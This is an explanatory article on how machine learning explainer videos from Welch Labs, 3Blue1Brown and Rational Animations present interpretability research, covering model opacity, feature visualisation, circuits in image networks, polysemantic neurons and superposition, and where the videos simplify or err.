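# How machine learning explainer videos present interpretability research and the opacity of AI models

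## What are these videos, and what does it mean to say that a model is opaque?

Machine learning explainer videos, mostly on YouTube, teach a general audience how artificial neural networks work, usually with animation and some mathematics. Since 2024, several widely watched ones have covered interpretability, which is research into what happens inside these networks. The research exists because large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, are opaque, meaning that an engineer can read every number in a model but nobody can say what most of those numbers do.

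Stephen Welch runs the channel Welch Labs. Frustrated with the teaching material then available, Welch posted a first video about neural networks in 2014 and ran the channel on the side for about ten years before going full time. In an interview for The Aperiodical's *-e^iπ to Watch*, Welch said the videos are meant for enthusiastic high schoolers, college students and anyone else with some technical background. A typical video is about 20 minutes long.

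3Blue1Brown is the channel of Grant Sanderson, who studied mathematics and computer science at Stanford and notes on the channel's *About* page that he is not a research mathematician. The channel had over 6 million subscribers in April 2024, according to the programmer Simon Willison's *Attention in transformers, visually explained* (2024). Justin Sun adapts many of its lessons into text for the channel's website.

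Rational Animations is a useful comparison because it does discuss AI risk. In *Introducing Rational Animations*, its founder, posting as Writer (2021), described it as a channel for spreading ideas about rationality and effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good. It is now a nonprofit studio with a strong focus on AI safety. In an appeal for board members made some time after October 2024, co-founder Emanuele Ascani said it had 450,000 subscribers and 32 million views.

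The videos in question, in order of release:

- **June 2024.** Rational Animations' *What Do Neural Networks Really Learn?* covers research on InceptionV1, a network that labels images. A mirror of the video showed 93,000 plays two weeks after release.
- **1 July 2024.** Welch Labs' *The moment we stopped understanding AI [AlexNet]* (2024) is about an image network from 2012.
- **31 August 2024.** Sanderson and Sun (2024), in *How might LLMs store facts*, build an imaginary piece of a language model that holds one fact about Michael Jordan.
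- **By September 2024.** In *AI can't cross this line and we don't know why*, Welch turns to scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, training data or computation. One copy online carries the date December 2025, but Maso Campus (2024) had reposted the video in September of the year before.
- **23 December 2024.** Welch Labs' *The Dark Matter of AI [Mechanistic Interpretability]* (2024) deals with sparse autoencoders, a tool for pulling readable concepts out of a language model.
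- **20 December 2025.** Welch Labs' *The most complex model we actually understand* (2025) follows a small network as it learns to add numbers the way a clock does.
- **From 7 June 2026.** Sanderson's *Reinventing Entropy* (2026) opened a planned three-part series on information theory, and *But what is Cross-Entropy?* (2026) continued it on 16 July. As Sanderson told newsletter readers, the original plan was one video on cross-entropy, the measure of prediction error in language-model training.

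### From a token to a prediction

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. They start out random. During training, an algorithm repeatedly changes all of them slightly to make the true next word in each example text a little more probable. Sanderson and Sun (2024) say in *Large Language Models explained briefly* that "no human ever deliberately sets those parameters". GPT-3, the OpenAI model whose dimensions 3Blue1Brown uses as its running example, has 175 billion of them.

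A network's weights stay fixed after training. An activation is a number, or list of numbers, that the network computes while processing an input, so a new input gives new activations. Sanderson and Sun (2024) distinguish the two by colour in *Transformers, the tech behind LLMs*, showing weights in blue or red and the data passing through in grey. A neuron is a small unit of the calculation that takes a weighted sum of the numbers coming in, adds a constant (the bias) and, in the simplest version, turns any negative result into zero.

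A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In one of Sanderson and Sun's examples, "cleverest" splits into "cle", "ve" and "rest". GPT-3 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and stores a vector, a list of 12,288 numbers, for each one. Each vector also defines a direction in a space with 12,288 dimensions, and training tends to give some directions a meaning.

The dot product measures how well two vectors line up. It is calculated by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. It is positive when the vectors point in roughly the same direction, zero when they are perpendicular and negative when they point in roughly opposite directions. Using a simple word model, Sanderson subtracted the vector for "cat" from the vector for "cats" to get a candidate direction for plurality. Plural nouns consistently had higher dot products with this direction than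 singular nouns did, and the values rose in order for "one", "two", "three" and "four".

Language models of this kind are transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer alternates between two operations, attention and the multilayer perceptron. Attention moves information between positions in the text, so the vector for "model" comes out differently after "fashion" than after "machine learning". The multilayer perceptron then works on each position separately. Each operation adds its output to the existing vector rather than replacing it, and researchers call the running sum at each position the residual stream.

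GPT-3 goes through 96 rounds of this. A last matrix converts the final vector into 50,257 scores, one per token. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. The program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the calculation again.

Sanderson and Sun's Michael Jordan example shows what a perceptron can do with a running sum, and it works even with a vector of only three entries, for "first name Michael", "last name Jordan" and "basketball". "Michael" and "Jordan" are separate tokens, so an earlier attention step must already have carried the first name to the second token's position. The vector at that position is (1, 1, 0).

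Now take a neuron with weights (1, 1, 0) and a bias of −1. The dot product is 1×1 + 1×1 + 0×0 = 2, and the bias brings it down to 1. That is positive, so the neuron is active. A further set of weights, (0, 0, 1), fixes what an active neuron adds to the running sum, in this case basketball. Other names leave the neuron at zero:

| Text | Vector in | Dot product | With bias | Neuron's value | Vector out |
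|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 1 | (1, 1, 1) |
| Michael Phelps | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | (1, 0, 0) |
| Alexis Jordan | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | (0, 1, 0) |

### Knowing the arithmetic and knowing what it means

Every entry in that table had a label, but a trained network has none, and the same neuron looks different without them. Suppose the direction for Michael is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the direction for Jordan is (−0.8, 0.6, 0). They are still perpendicular and have length one. "Michael Jordan" is now their sum, (−0.2, 1.4, 0), and the neuron's weights become the same three numbers. The dot product is 0.04 + 1.96 = 2, the bias lowers it to 1, and the neuron adds basketball to the running sum as before. Michael Phelps still gives zero.

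But somebody who found the weights (−0.2, 1.4, 0) in a file could not tell from them that the neuron had anything to do with a basketball player. The example is also much smaller than a real model. In GPT-3, each neuron has 12,288 incoming weights, and each of the 96 perceptrons has 49,152 neurons, for a total of about 4.7 million neurons. Sanderson and Sun warn that a single neuron in a real model very rarely stands for one clean thing, possibly because of superposition, the packing of more concepts into a space than it has dimensions.

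The sentence "nobody understands how these models work" is largely true if it means that nobody can say what most of the learned numbers stand for, or by what procedure they lead to a given answer. It is false if it means that nobody knows what calculation the model performs, because anyone who has the weights could in principle reproduce the model's probabilities with pencil and paper, given an absurd amount of time. A chatbot can answer the same question differently on different days because of the random draw at the end, but the calculation before that draw is deterministic.

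People often use a point about one meaning of "opaque" to argue about the other. "It's only matrix multiplication" correctly rebuts the false claim that nobody knows what operations a model performs, but it doesn't address the true claim that people don't fully understand what those operations mean. Secrecy is a separate problem. A company that withholds its weights keeps outsiders from reading them, but its own engineers can read them all and still not know what they mean.

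Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, contrasts AI models with ordinary software such as a food-delivery app. If the app lets a customer tip the driver, that is because a person programmed it to. Chris Olah, whose team began studying the internals of image networks in 2015, takes the comparison further in his 2023 talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and then compile it into a binary file, which people mostly can't. Training a network goes straight from a goal to something like the binary. In this analogy, the weights are the compiled program, the activations are its state while it runs, and a neuron or combination of neurons is something like a variable.

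Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to use a network's weights and activations to work out the procedure it has learned. In its description of the video *What Do Neural Networks Really Learn?*, Rational Animations gives an ambitious version of this goal, which is to reverse-engineer the algorithms precisely rather than just get a broad idea of them.

The analogy is imperfect because a compiled program once had source code to recover, while a network never had any, and nothing guarantees that a tidy procedure lies underneath. Whether one does is an empirical question, and Olah's main evidence that it often does comes from image networks. In those networks, a single weight is hard to interpret on its own, but it often makes sense once researchers know what the neurons at both ends respond to. For instance, a neuron for dog heads excites a neuron for dog heads with necks, provided that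 the head is on the correct side. Olah guesses that reverse-engineering any interesting network is harder than reverse-engineering the Linux kernel, the core of a major operating system, with no prior knowledge of it. That would make the task very hard, but not impossible.

Understanding in this second sense also comes in degrees. Sanderson and Sun cite December 2023 work in which Google DeepMind researchers studied how models match athletes to their sports. The researchers found signs that the facts are stored in the multilayer perceptrons, but did not fully explain how. Knowing where the facts are stored is real progress, but it is still far from knowing a procedure that someone could write down.

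Even the field's basic vocabulary is unsettled. Researchers usually say they are looking for features, which are properties of the input that a network represents internally, such as "this is a curve" or "this is a dog's head". They usually take a feature to be a direction in the space of activations, like the directions for Michael and Jordan above. When an audience member asked for a definition, Olah admitted to having no very compelling one. Olah did not want it to depend on what humans find understandable, and leaned towards "a fundamental unit of the neural network's computation", but did not know how to make that exact. More than two years later, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) listed problems the field had yet to solve. Its contributors include researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two of the companies whose results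 the videos explain.

### Four checks

A video on this subject can mislead viewers in several ways, not only by being wrong. Asking four questions catches most of these problems.

Sometimes simple arithmetic can show whether a claim was right when the video maker made it. Sanderson and Sun say that one of GPT-3's perceptron matrices has 604 million weights, and 49,152 × 12,288 is 603,979,776. Claims about what researchers found take longer to check, because someone has to go back to the paper.

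Every explainer simplifies, which does no harm as long as the maker tells viewers where. Sanderson and Sun tell readers that they will pretend tokens are whole words. They also use a well-known example in which taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen", but they add that in the model Sanderson tried, the true vector for "queen" was some way from that result.

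Sanderson and Sun preserve the researchers' uncertainty when they describe DeepMind's work on facts about athletes. They say that facts "seem" to live in the perceptrons, though the line would be neater without that word, and they call the results partial.

*Does the claim still hold?* This is the hardest test for a video maker, who can fail it without having made a mistake. In the Rational Animations script, Arthur Frost illustrates the size of current state-of-the-art systems with Meta's LLaMA2 and its 70 billion parameters, an example that was bound to become outdated. Statements about what researchers don't know can become outdated even more easily. Frost describes a group of neurons that respond to cat faces, fox faces and also cars, and writes of the cars, "We don't know." A single later paper can make that statement false, while the video stays online unchanged.

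## Did understanding stop with AlexNet, and what do the videos show inside image networks?

The title of Welch Labs' *The moment we stopped understanding AI [AlexNet]* (2024) implies that people understood AI until AlexNet. AlexNet is an image classifier that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton presented in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). Given a photograph, it calculates a probability for each of 1,000 labels, such as "tabby cat" or "aircraft carrier". In the 2012 ImageNet competition, its five best guesses missed the right label about 15% of the time. Methods that relied on hand-designed features missed it about 26% of the time, according to Manning's *The AlexNet Moment*.

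### Inside AlexNet

AlexNet has 60 million parameters and 650,000 neurons. Its first five layers are convolutional, which means they slide small grids of weights, called filters or kernels, across the image. At each position, the network takes the dot product of the weights and the pixel values underneath.

A simple filter might have four weights, +1 and +1 in the top row and −1 and −1 in the bottom row. If an image patch has brightness 9 in the top row and 1 in the bottom row, the result is 9 + 9 − 1 − 1 = 16. A uniformly grey patch gives 0. If the bright side is on the left instead, the result is 9 + 1 − 9 − 1, which is also 0. So this filter picks out horizontal edges with the bright side on top. The results for every position form a new grid called an activation map, which Welch displays as a picture that glows wherever the filter matches.

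AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each with separate weights for red, green and blue. Displaying the trained weights as small colour images shows that many of the filters respond to edges at particular angles and others to blobs of colour. The second layer's weights can't be displayed this way because its input has 96 channels, one from each first-layer filter, instead of three colours. In a January university lecture, Farhadi and Pratt (2026) told students that displaying the filters of higher layers is possible but "not that interesting".

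For the deeper layers, Welch therefore looks at which images produce strong activations. As Medi recounts in a written version of the video, also called *The moment we stopped understanding AI [AlexNet]*, one filter in the fifth layer responds to faces, although none of the training labels was for faces. Few ImageNet labels are for people, but people appear in many of the photographs, often with labeled objects such as bow ties and flutes, so a face is useful evidence that one of those objects is present.

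Just before assigning labels, AlexNet reduces each image to 4,096 numbers, the coordinates of a point in 4,096-dimensional space. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. In this space, the nearest neighbours of an elephant photograph are other elephant photographs, even if their pixels are quite different.

Raw pixels are much worse for this. Suppose a row of four pixels has the striped pattern 0, 9, 0, 9. Shifting the stripes by one pixel gives 9, 0, 9, 0, which is √(4 × 81) = 18 from the original. A plain grey row with brightness 4.5 is only √(4 × 20.25) = 9 away, so the pixel distance from the stripes to plain grey is smaller than the distance to the same stripes shifted slightly.

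The pictures of first-layer filters and the nearest-neighbour comparison both come from the paper in which Krizhevsky and colleagues introduced AlexNet, so the work of interpreting the network started there.

### The activation atlas

The video then turns to the activation atlas, a map of what a network represents at a given layer. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, in the online journal Distill. They ran a million training images through a network and recorded the activations at one random location in each image. An algorithm placed the resulting lists of numbers on a flat map, with similar lists close together. They then divided the map into a grid, averaged the activations in each cell and generated an image that would produce roughly that average. One region shows animal heads, and others show fur, legs, sand,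 water or fruit.

The atlas shows InceptionV1, the network that won the ImageNet classification contest in 2014, rather than AlexNet. Welch credits the article in the video's description and sells atlas posters named after InceptionV1's layers. Still, a viewer who has just learned about AlexNet's 4,096 numbers could easily mistake the atlas for a map of them. Some viewers do mix up the sources. For example, *The moment we stopped understanding AI (AlexNet)*, a published set of notes, credits the AlexNet paper with synthetic images from later work.

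The atlas also looks more orderly than the evidence justifies. According to an automatic summary by Video Highlight, the video follows a smooth path from zebras to tigers to leopards. Carter and colleagues warn that people draw such paths on the flat map afterwards, without necessarily knowing how they run through the original space. The layout can change a lot with the mapping algorithm's settings. Because each cell shows an average of activations from real images, the atlas does not show how the network combines simpler parts.

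But it did help the researchers predict mistakes. When they compared "grey whale" with "great white shark", they noticed that one detector seemed to respond both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. They pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's top label changed to great white shark. They tried ten such patches on 1,000 images each, and the label changed to the intended one about two times in five. These predictions are better evidence than the map's appearance that it captures something the network uses. However, Carter and colleagues tried this on only one model and said that not every comparison gave such a patch.

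### What AlexNet replaced

Before AlexNet, the leading image classifiers relied on features designed by experts. One well-known method, SIFT, finds distinctive points in an image and describes how the brightness changes around each one. People chose every step and could explain why it was there, but nobody could explain a filter in AlexNet's third layer that way.

Even so, engineers usually passed these features to a classifier whose weights they had fitted to examples, and it could be hard to say why the whole system mislabelled a particular photograph. One commenter under Welch Labs' video objected that hand-crafted systems were no easier to understand than AlexNet, and that understanding of neural networks has only improved since. The commenter is right about the improvement, but the comparison with AlexNet goes too far because each designed feature had a known purpose.

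Earlier neural networks are an even bigger problem for the title, because they were opaque too. In the 1980s, Hinton and others popularised backpropagation, an algorithm for working out how to adjust each weight during training. Yann LeCun then used it to train networks that could read handwriting, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. These networks also learned their weights from data, with no explanation of what the weights did. Carter and colleagues wrote in 2019 that researchers had historically understood little about hidden layers, the ones between input and output, except the first. This is consistent with AlexNet, whose first layer is the readable one.

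AlexNet changed the scale of these networks and their place in the field. LeCun's LeNet-5 had about 60,000 parameters, a thousandth of AlexNet's 60 million, and Krizhevsky and colleagues had roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as LeCun had in 1997, according to third-party notes on Welch Labs' video. (The notes describe the next step, to a ChatGPT with over a trillion parameters, as another thousandfold increase, but it would be more than 16,000-fold, and Welch marks the sources for GPT-4's size as speculative.) Networks that learned their own features had been a minority interest, but after 2012 they displaced hand-designed systems. The video is right that opacity started to matter for the whole field in 2012, though its title is wrong about when neural networks became opaque.

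### Finding out what a neuron responds to

Rational Animations' *What Do Neural Networks Really Learn?* also covers InceptionV1, but explains the methods in more detail. Arthur Frost's script starts with the simplest method, running a large collection of images through the network to see which ones activate a neuron most. For one channel (the same neuron repeated at every position in the image), the top images all show dogs.

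This doesn't prove that the channel detects dogs. Photographs of dogs also contain fur, snouts, collars and grass, and any of these could be activating it. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) therefore recommend generating an image from scratch, which helps separate what causes the activation from what tends to appear alongside it.

The procedure resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes. A program starts with random pixels and calculates whether making each one slightly brighter or darker would raise the neuron's activation. It then changes all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the activation and repeats this many times.

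On its own, this produces something that looks like static and activates the neuron very strongly. Frost writes, "We don't know why it's that specifically." Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had a partial answer seven years before the video. InceptionV1 shrinks the image as it processes it, by skipping positions or merging neighbouring ones. Working backwards through these operations to find how to change each pixel leaves a checkerboard pattern in the result. The static also seems closely related to adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that fool a network. The researchers didn't claim to understand the static fully, so Frost's "we don't know" is defensible, but it leaves out their partial explanation.

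Frost explains the remedy correctly. Before each step, the program shifts the image slightly, rotates it and changes its size. A dog's head is still recognizable after these changes, but static loses much of its effect because it depends on the exact position of its pixels. Only patterns that survive the changes can build up over many steps. At each of 2,560 steps in the 2017 article, the program shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

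The script explains another part of the remedy less completely. Frost says that the program adjusts smooth waves that add up to an image, rather than individual pixels, and that this makes the changes smoother. But with ordinary gradient descent, the basic method of following the slope, switching from pixels to waves makes no difference by itself, and the smoother changes come from how the waves are scaled.

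Suppose each wave has a dial, and the wave's strength is the dial setting multiplied by a scale. If a fine-grained wave has a scale of 1/10, turning its dial has a tenth of the effect. The slope the program follows is also a tenth as steep, so the program turns the dial only a tenth as far. The wave therefore changes a hundredth as much at each step. Fine patterns like static can still form, but more slowly than broad shapes. Frost credits the method to "the original Circuits piece", but it was already in the 2017 article.

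With these changes, the supposed dog detector produces an image of snouts inside snouts, which suggests that it responds to snouts rather than whole dogs. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert describe a similar case, in which an optimised image suggested that a neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads. They then generated several images at once, with an extra term in the calculation that rewarded differences between them, and some had no eyes. Fur texture turned out to be a better description, and one of the photographs that activated the neuron showed a spoon with a colour and texture close to dog fur. Frost's comparison with natural science, where researchers make predictions and slowly gain confidence, fits this kind of work.

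### Building curves, dogs and cars

A label for one neuron doesn't explain how the network computes that neuron's response, so researchers study circuits, which are groups of features and the weights that connect them. Frost's main example comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which examines a family of early-layer neurons that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels.

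The evidence for these curve detectors is unusually thorough. Photographs that activate them contain curves, and so do images optimised to activate them. The detectors respond to drawn curves but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. When researchers rotate a curve, one detector's activation falls as the next one's rises, and the family covers all 360 degrees. Later neurons that use these detectors respond to things that involve curves, such as circles and spirals.

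The weights are readable as well. A 5 × 5 grid of weights connects an early, simpler curve detector to a later one, and its strong positive values form a curve. The later neuron therefore activates when the earlier detector finds pieces of curve at the right places along a longer one. Frost calls this a "pixel-by-pixel curve detector", which is a bit misleading, since the network builds it mainly from earlier curve and line detectors.

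Frost adds that researchers can write a curve detector themselves. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), they did this by setting the weights of a small network by hand, and its neurons responded to curves of different sizes and orientations roughly as InceptionV1's do. This is stronger evidence than any picture, because someone with a badly wrong idea of the algorithm would be unlikely to build a working imitation. But Olah and colleagues mention many smaller weights whose role they don't understand, and they can't rule out that something else occasionally activates the neurons.

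A circle detector in the next layer combines the curves. A curve that fits the top left of a circle excites the detector when it appears at the top left and inhibits the detector when it appears at the bottom right. The other curves work the same way.

The circuit for dogs combines larger parts. InceptionV1 has separate neurons for dog heads that face left and right. The left-facing head neuron excites a neuron for left-facing heads with necks and inhibits the right-facing version of that neuron. The left and right paths later merge into neurons that respond to a dog facing either way. A published summary of the article, *Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits*, describes the same two paths. It makes sense that the network has such specific neurons for dogs, because more than 100 of the 1,000 labels in its training data are kinds of dog.

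To detect cars, the network combines detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies. One neuron responds most to windows at the top, wheels at the bottom and a car body in between. This account can be tested by turning a photograph of a car upside down, which should reduce the neuron's activation if the account is right.

Frost's script contains two small errors that don't affect the explanation. Frost slightly overstates how common curve detectors are, writing that they "basically show up in all image detectors". *Curve Detectors* claims only that they were found in every vision model explored in detail. The script also dates the collection of circuits articles to May 2020, before the release of GPT-3. *Zoom In* came out that March, but *Curve Circuits* didn't follow until January 2021.

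A more important omission is that researchers disagreed about whether such features were meaningful at all. Some suspected that networks mostly rely on texture, and that apparent object detectors were really detecting textures that happened to match the objects. Olah remembers a longtime colleague remarking matter-of-factly that all interpretability research was "bullshit". The work on curves is a good reply to these doubts, but only for curves. Dog-head detectors are harder to test as thoroughly because synthetic examples take much more effort to make, although Olah and colleagues suggested using a 3D model of a dog's head.

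### Neurons with more than one meaning

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, like the ones in Frost's script that respond to cat faces, fox faces and cars. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic.

The example comes from *Feature Visualization*, which found it by generating several different images at once. A single optimised image might have shown only one of the animals, making the neuron look like an ordinary face detector. But forcing the images to differ can add things that don't belong, such as stray eyes, so researchers need to check the results against real photographs.

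Three years later, Olah and colleagues described the same neuron as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, dropping foxes from the earlier description and adding the legs. They also addressed the objection that cats and cars might share some subtle visual property. They rejected it because the optimised images show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things.

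Polysemantic neurons make circuits much harder to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships, and researchers can't consider them one at a time. To explain the cars, Frost suggests only that a network may combine things that rarely appear in the same picture. *Zoom In* had already offered a broader explanation in 2020, called superposition, in which a network spreads features across many neurons to fit more features in. Its example, as Dynamically Typed's *Distill* notes, involves neurons that respond to both cars and dogs.

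According to third-party notes on another Welch Labs video, *The Dark Matter of AI [Mechanistic Interpretability]* (2024), researchers discovered polysemantic neurons while studying language models, whereas neurons in vision models cleanly detect things like faces or cars. In another, milder entry, language models show the problem more than vision models do. Neither entry quotes Welch, so the stronger version may be the note-taker's.

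The milder version is reasonable. Olah and colleagues spent thousands of hours studying neurons in image networks and found that the typical one was understandable. The stronger version is false. The neuron that responds to cats, foxes and cars is in a vision model. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert published it in 2017, years before the work on language models that the video covers. Welch had listed their article as a reference for the AlexNet video less than six months earlier.

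### Later work on vision models

Researchers have also had reason to question how far they can trust the pictures. An optimised image is unlike any photograph, so a network could in principle process it through different neurons, and the image would then be poor evidence of how the network normally behaves. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a decision, also looked convincing, but many of them failed simple sanity checks in 2018. Feature visualisation went without good checks of this kind for longer. There is stronger evidence for the curve detectors than for the snout detector because it includes weights, drawn curves and a handmade copy, while the evidence for the snout detector in the video is mostly pictures.

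More recent work relies less on single neurons. In *A Beautiful Puzzle* (2026), Lang interviewed Thomas Fel, who had spent almost two years studying large vision models at Harvard's Kempner Institute. Fel's group used dictionary learning, a method that looks for a set of simple patterns that can be combined to rebuild many complicated signals. They spent three months examining the concepts inside a leading vision model and concluded that a model can use nearly perpendicular directions to represent far more features than it has neurons.

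That is hard to reconcile with the idea of clean vision neurons, because if there are more features than neurons, some neurons must take part in more than one feature. It also suggests that the cat, fox and car neuron was not just an oddity of a 2014 network.

Fel hopes that the models run a simple algorithm. In recent work, colleagues compressed large vision models into surprisingly small blocks that are applied repeatedly, with little loss of performance. Fel takes this as a sign that the algorithm is compact. But a compact algorithm isn't necessarily readable, and Fel's group hasn't written it down yet.

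Fel prefers to call a model a "glass box" rather than a black box because its weights are visible. It is unclear how much of the work on one model carries over to the next. Fel told Lang that the answer depends on the time of day. In the morning, Fel thinks the same principles recur across models, as they do in the anatomy of different species. At night, Fel worries that researchers have to start over with each new model.

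## How does 3Blue1Brown explain superposition, and where did it go wrong?

3Blue1Brown introduces superposition near the end of *How might LLMs store facts* to explain why the lesson's main example is probably unrealistic. Sanderson and Sun suggest that real neurons rarely represent a single feature as cleanly as their Michael Jordan neuron does, because networks store more features than they have dimensions. The idea is sound, but the video illustrated it with a mathematically impossible demonstration.

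### A neuron that works as an AND gate

With a bias of −1, the lesson's neuron has a value of 1 for Michael Jordan, 0 for someone with only one of those names, and −1 for someone with neither.

The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then turns negative numbers into zero. This makes the neuron behave like an AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. Without the ReLU, the neuron would output −1 for a person with neither name, and the network would subtract basketball from that person's vector.

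In the full perceptron, the neuron's incoming weights are one row of a large matrix, and Sanderson and Sun suggest thinking of each row as a question about the vector. An active neuron adds one column of a second matrix to the vector. In the example, that column is the direction for basketball, but it could also include other facts about Jordan, such as the Chicago Bulls or the number 23.

The two matrices have about 1.2 billion weights. GPT-3 has 96 such pairs, which total about 116 billion weights, or two thirds of the model. Most of GPT-3 is therefore opaque to anyone who can't interpret the perceptrons.

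In the script for the video version, Sanderson and Sun call this a "toy example" and say it shows how a perceptron could store a fact "at least in principle". They say the rows certainly are directions and the columns are what an active neuron adds, but the row for Michael Jordan is made up, and nobody has found one in GPT-3.

### What Google DeepMind found in a real model

Sanderson says in the video that a conversation with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind inspired the layout of the example. Nanda's team had already tested a version of the same gate on a real language model. The lesson cites *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), a series of posts reporting the results.

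"Fact Finding" studies how Pythia 2.8B, a fairly small language model, recalls whether each of 1,500 athletes plays baseball, basketball or American football. The paper reduces the model to the parts needed for this task, which are a step that brings the first name to the last name's position and five perceptron layers after it, with about 50,000 neurons in total. This reduced model still got 86% of the sports right on a filtered set of names.

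The third post in Google DeepMind's series contains almost the same formula for the gate as the lesson, ReLU(is_michael + is_jordan − 1). One such neuron per athlete would involve no superposition, so the team tested a more complicated hypothesis, in which many neurons each independently compute an AND of the two names and each adds everything the model knows about that athlete.

If that were true, the five layers wouldn't depend on each other's results. But when the researchers replaced the signals passing between layers with their averages, the model's performance dropped significantly, so later layers were evidently using the earlier layers' results.

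The same neurons should also have mattered for every fact about an athlete. The researchers found nine facts that Pythia knew about Michael Jordan, disabled neurons one at a time and measured how much worse the model recalled each fact. The effects on different facts were almost uncorrelated, except for the years of Jordan's NBA draft and an Olympic appearance. Sanderson and Sun's suggestion that one column could add basketball, the Bulls and the number 23 together is possible in principle, but Pythia doesn't seem to work that way.

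A third test measured where the model computes the AND. It took a neuron's value for the full name, subtracted its values for the two half-matches, and added its value for a name that matches neither half. For the lesson's neuron, this gives 1 − 0 − 0 + (−1) = 0 before the ReLU and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 after it, so the ReLU produces the entire quantity. In Pythia neurons that directly affect the answer, the researchers found that the neuron's own activation function typically contributed only about 23% of this quantity, and that earlier layers had already produced most of it.

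The team then considered a two-stage process, which it called "hash and lookup". A network would first scramble each full name into a vector unlike that of any other name, and then look up the sport. This could avoid a problem that arises when a neuron simply adds a score for the first name to a score for the last name. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but their scores have the same combined total as those of two invented players, Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. If both real players score above zero, at least one of the invented players must too.

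The evidence for this was mixed. The early layers did break up the simple sum of the two names, usually by 60% to 70%. But if they only scrambled the names, the sport would stay hidden until the lookup. Instead, a simple classifier could partly read the sport from the early layers, and its accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer. There was even a single neuron that helped with baseball. It was more active for a baseball player than for another athlete about 89% of the time, but on Wikipedia text it also responded to the word "External" in "External links".

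Google DeepMind's team tried to reverse-engineer the lookup but wrote that it had "mostly failed at the ambitious version of this goal". Its evidence covers one model and one kind of fact, and the team warns that the third test involved many subjective choices.

Sanderson and Sun give only one reason to doubt their example, which is that real neurons rarely represent a single clean feature. They don't mention that the researchers had tested a similar example and found that recalling a fact takes several layers, with different neurons for different facts.

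There may also be a deeper obstacle than superposition. In the fourth post, Google DeepMind's team argues that pure memorisation has no intermediate steps to find. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Lakers doesn't help to work out Donovan Mitchell's team, so the network gains nothing from grouping the two players in a meaningful way. A neuron might have the value 3 for LeBron James, 1 for the baseball player Aaron Judge and other values for everybody else, and that list would be the only explanation of the neuron. If this is right, untangling superposed features won't make every part of a model readable. The argument is conceptual, and the team accepts that names carry some hints about sports, but it fits what the researchers found.

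### Making room for more directions

A space with *n* dimensions can hold at most *n* mutually perpendicular directions. If features have perpendicular directions, a network can add one feature to a vector without changing the vector's dot product with any other feature's direction. Superposition uses directions that are only nearly perpendicular, which fits far more features into the space but makes each one interfere slightly with the others.

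Two random vectors in a high-dimensional space are usually close to perpendicular. If a vector has *d* entries, each set to +1/√d or −1/√d by a coin flip, its length is exactly 1. The dot product of two such vectors is a sum of *d* terms, each +1/d or −1/d, and most of them cancel, typically leaving a total of about 1/√d in size. In 100 dimensions that is 0.1, or 5.7 degrees from perpendicular. In GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions it is 0.009, or about half a degree.

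Large dot products are extremely rare in high dimensions. The Longest path search blog post *There are exponentially many vectors with small inner product* proves that, in d dimensions, the chance that a dot product exceeds a tolerance ε is at most e^(−dε²/2). Including large negative dot products doubles this bound.

We can choose vectors one at a time from all the patterns of signs. Each chosen vector rules out at most a fraction 2e^(−dε²/2) of the patterns, so another is always available until the list has at least ½e^(dε²/2) vectors. This count eventually grows very quickly because the number of dimensions, d, is in the exponent.

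Sanderson and Sun credit this to the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which is about fitting points into fewer dimensions. In one common form, any *k* points fit into a little over 8 ln(*k*)/ε² dimensions, with every squared distance changing by at most a fraction ε. The lemma translates directly into a statement about nearly perpendicular vectors, though Longest path search doubts this, because perpendicular vectors stay nearly perpendicular when their distances barely change. Luisto (2025) goes through the steps in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*.

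However, the lemma gives only a weak lower bound on how many nearly perpendicular vectors can fit in a space. Luisto calculates that, with a tolerance of 0.1, it guarantees more vectors than dimensions only when there are at least about 30,000 dimensions. In 768 dimensions, even with a much looser tolerance of one third, it guarantees only 13 vectors, although 768 perpendicular ones exist. The lemma covers every possible set of points, and preserving the distances within any such set is harder than finding one set of nearly perpendicular directions.

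### Ten thousand vectors in 100 dimensions

Sanderson illustrated the idea with a short Python program. It started with 10,000 random vectors in 100 dimensions and repeatedly nudged them closer to perpendicular to one another. The resulting plot seemed to show that every pair was between 89 and 91 degrees apart.

The written lesson now says this was a mistake. A few pairs had dot products near 1 or −1, so the vectors pointed in nearly the same or opposite directions. These pairs were easy to miss at the edges of the plot. The program's cost function, the quantity it was designed to reduce, barely penalised them.

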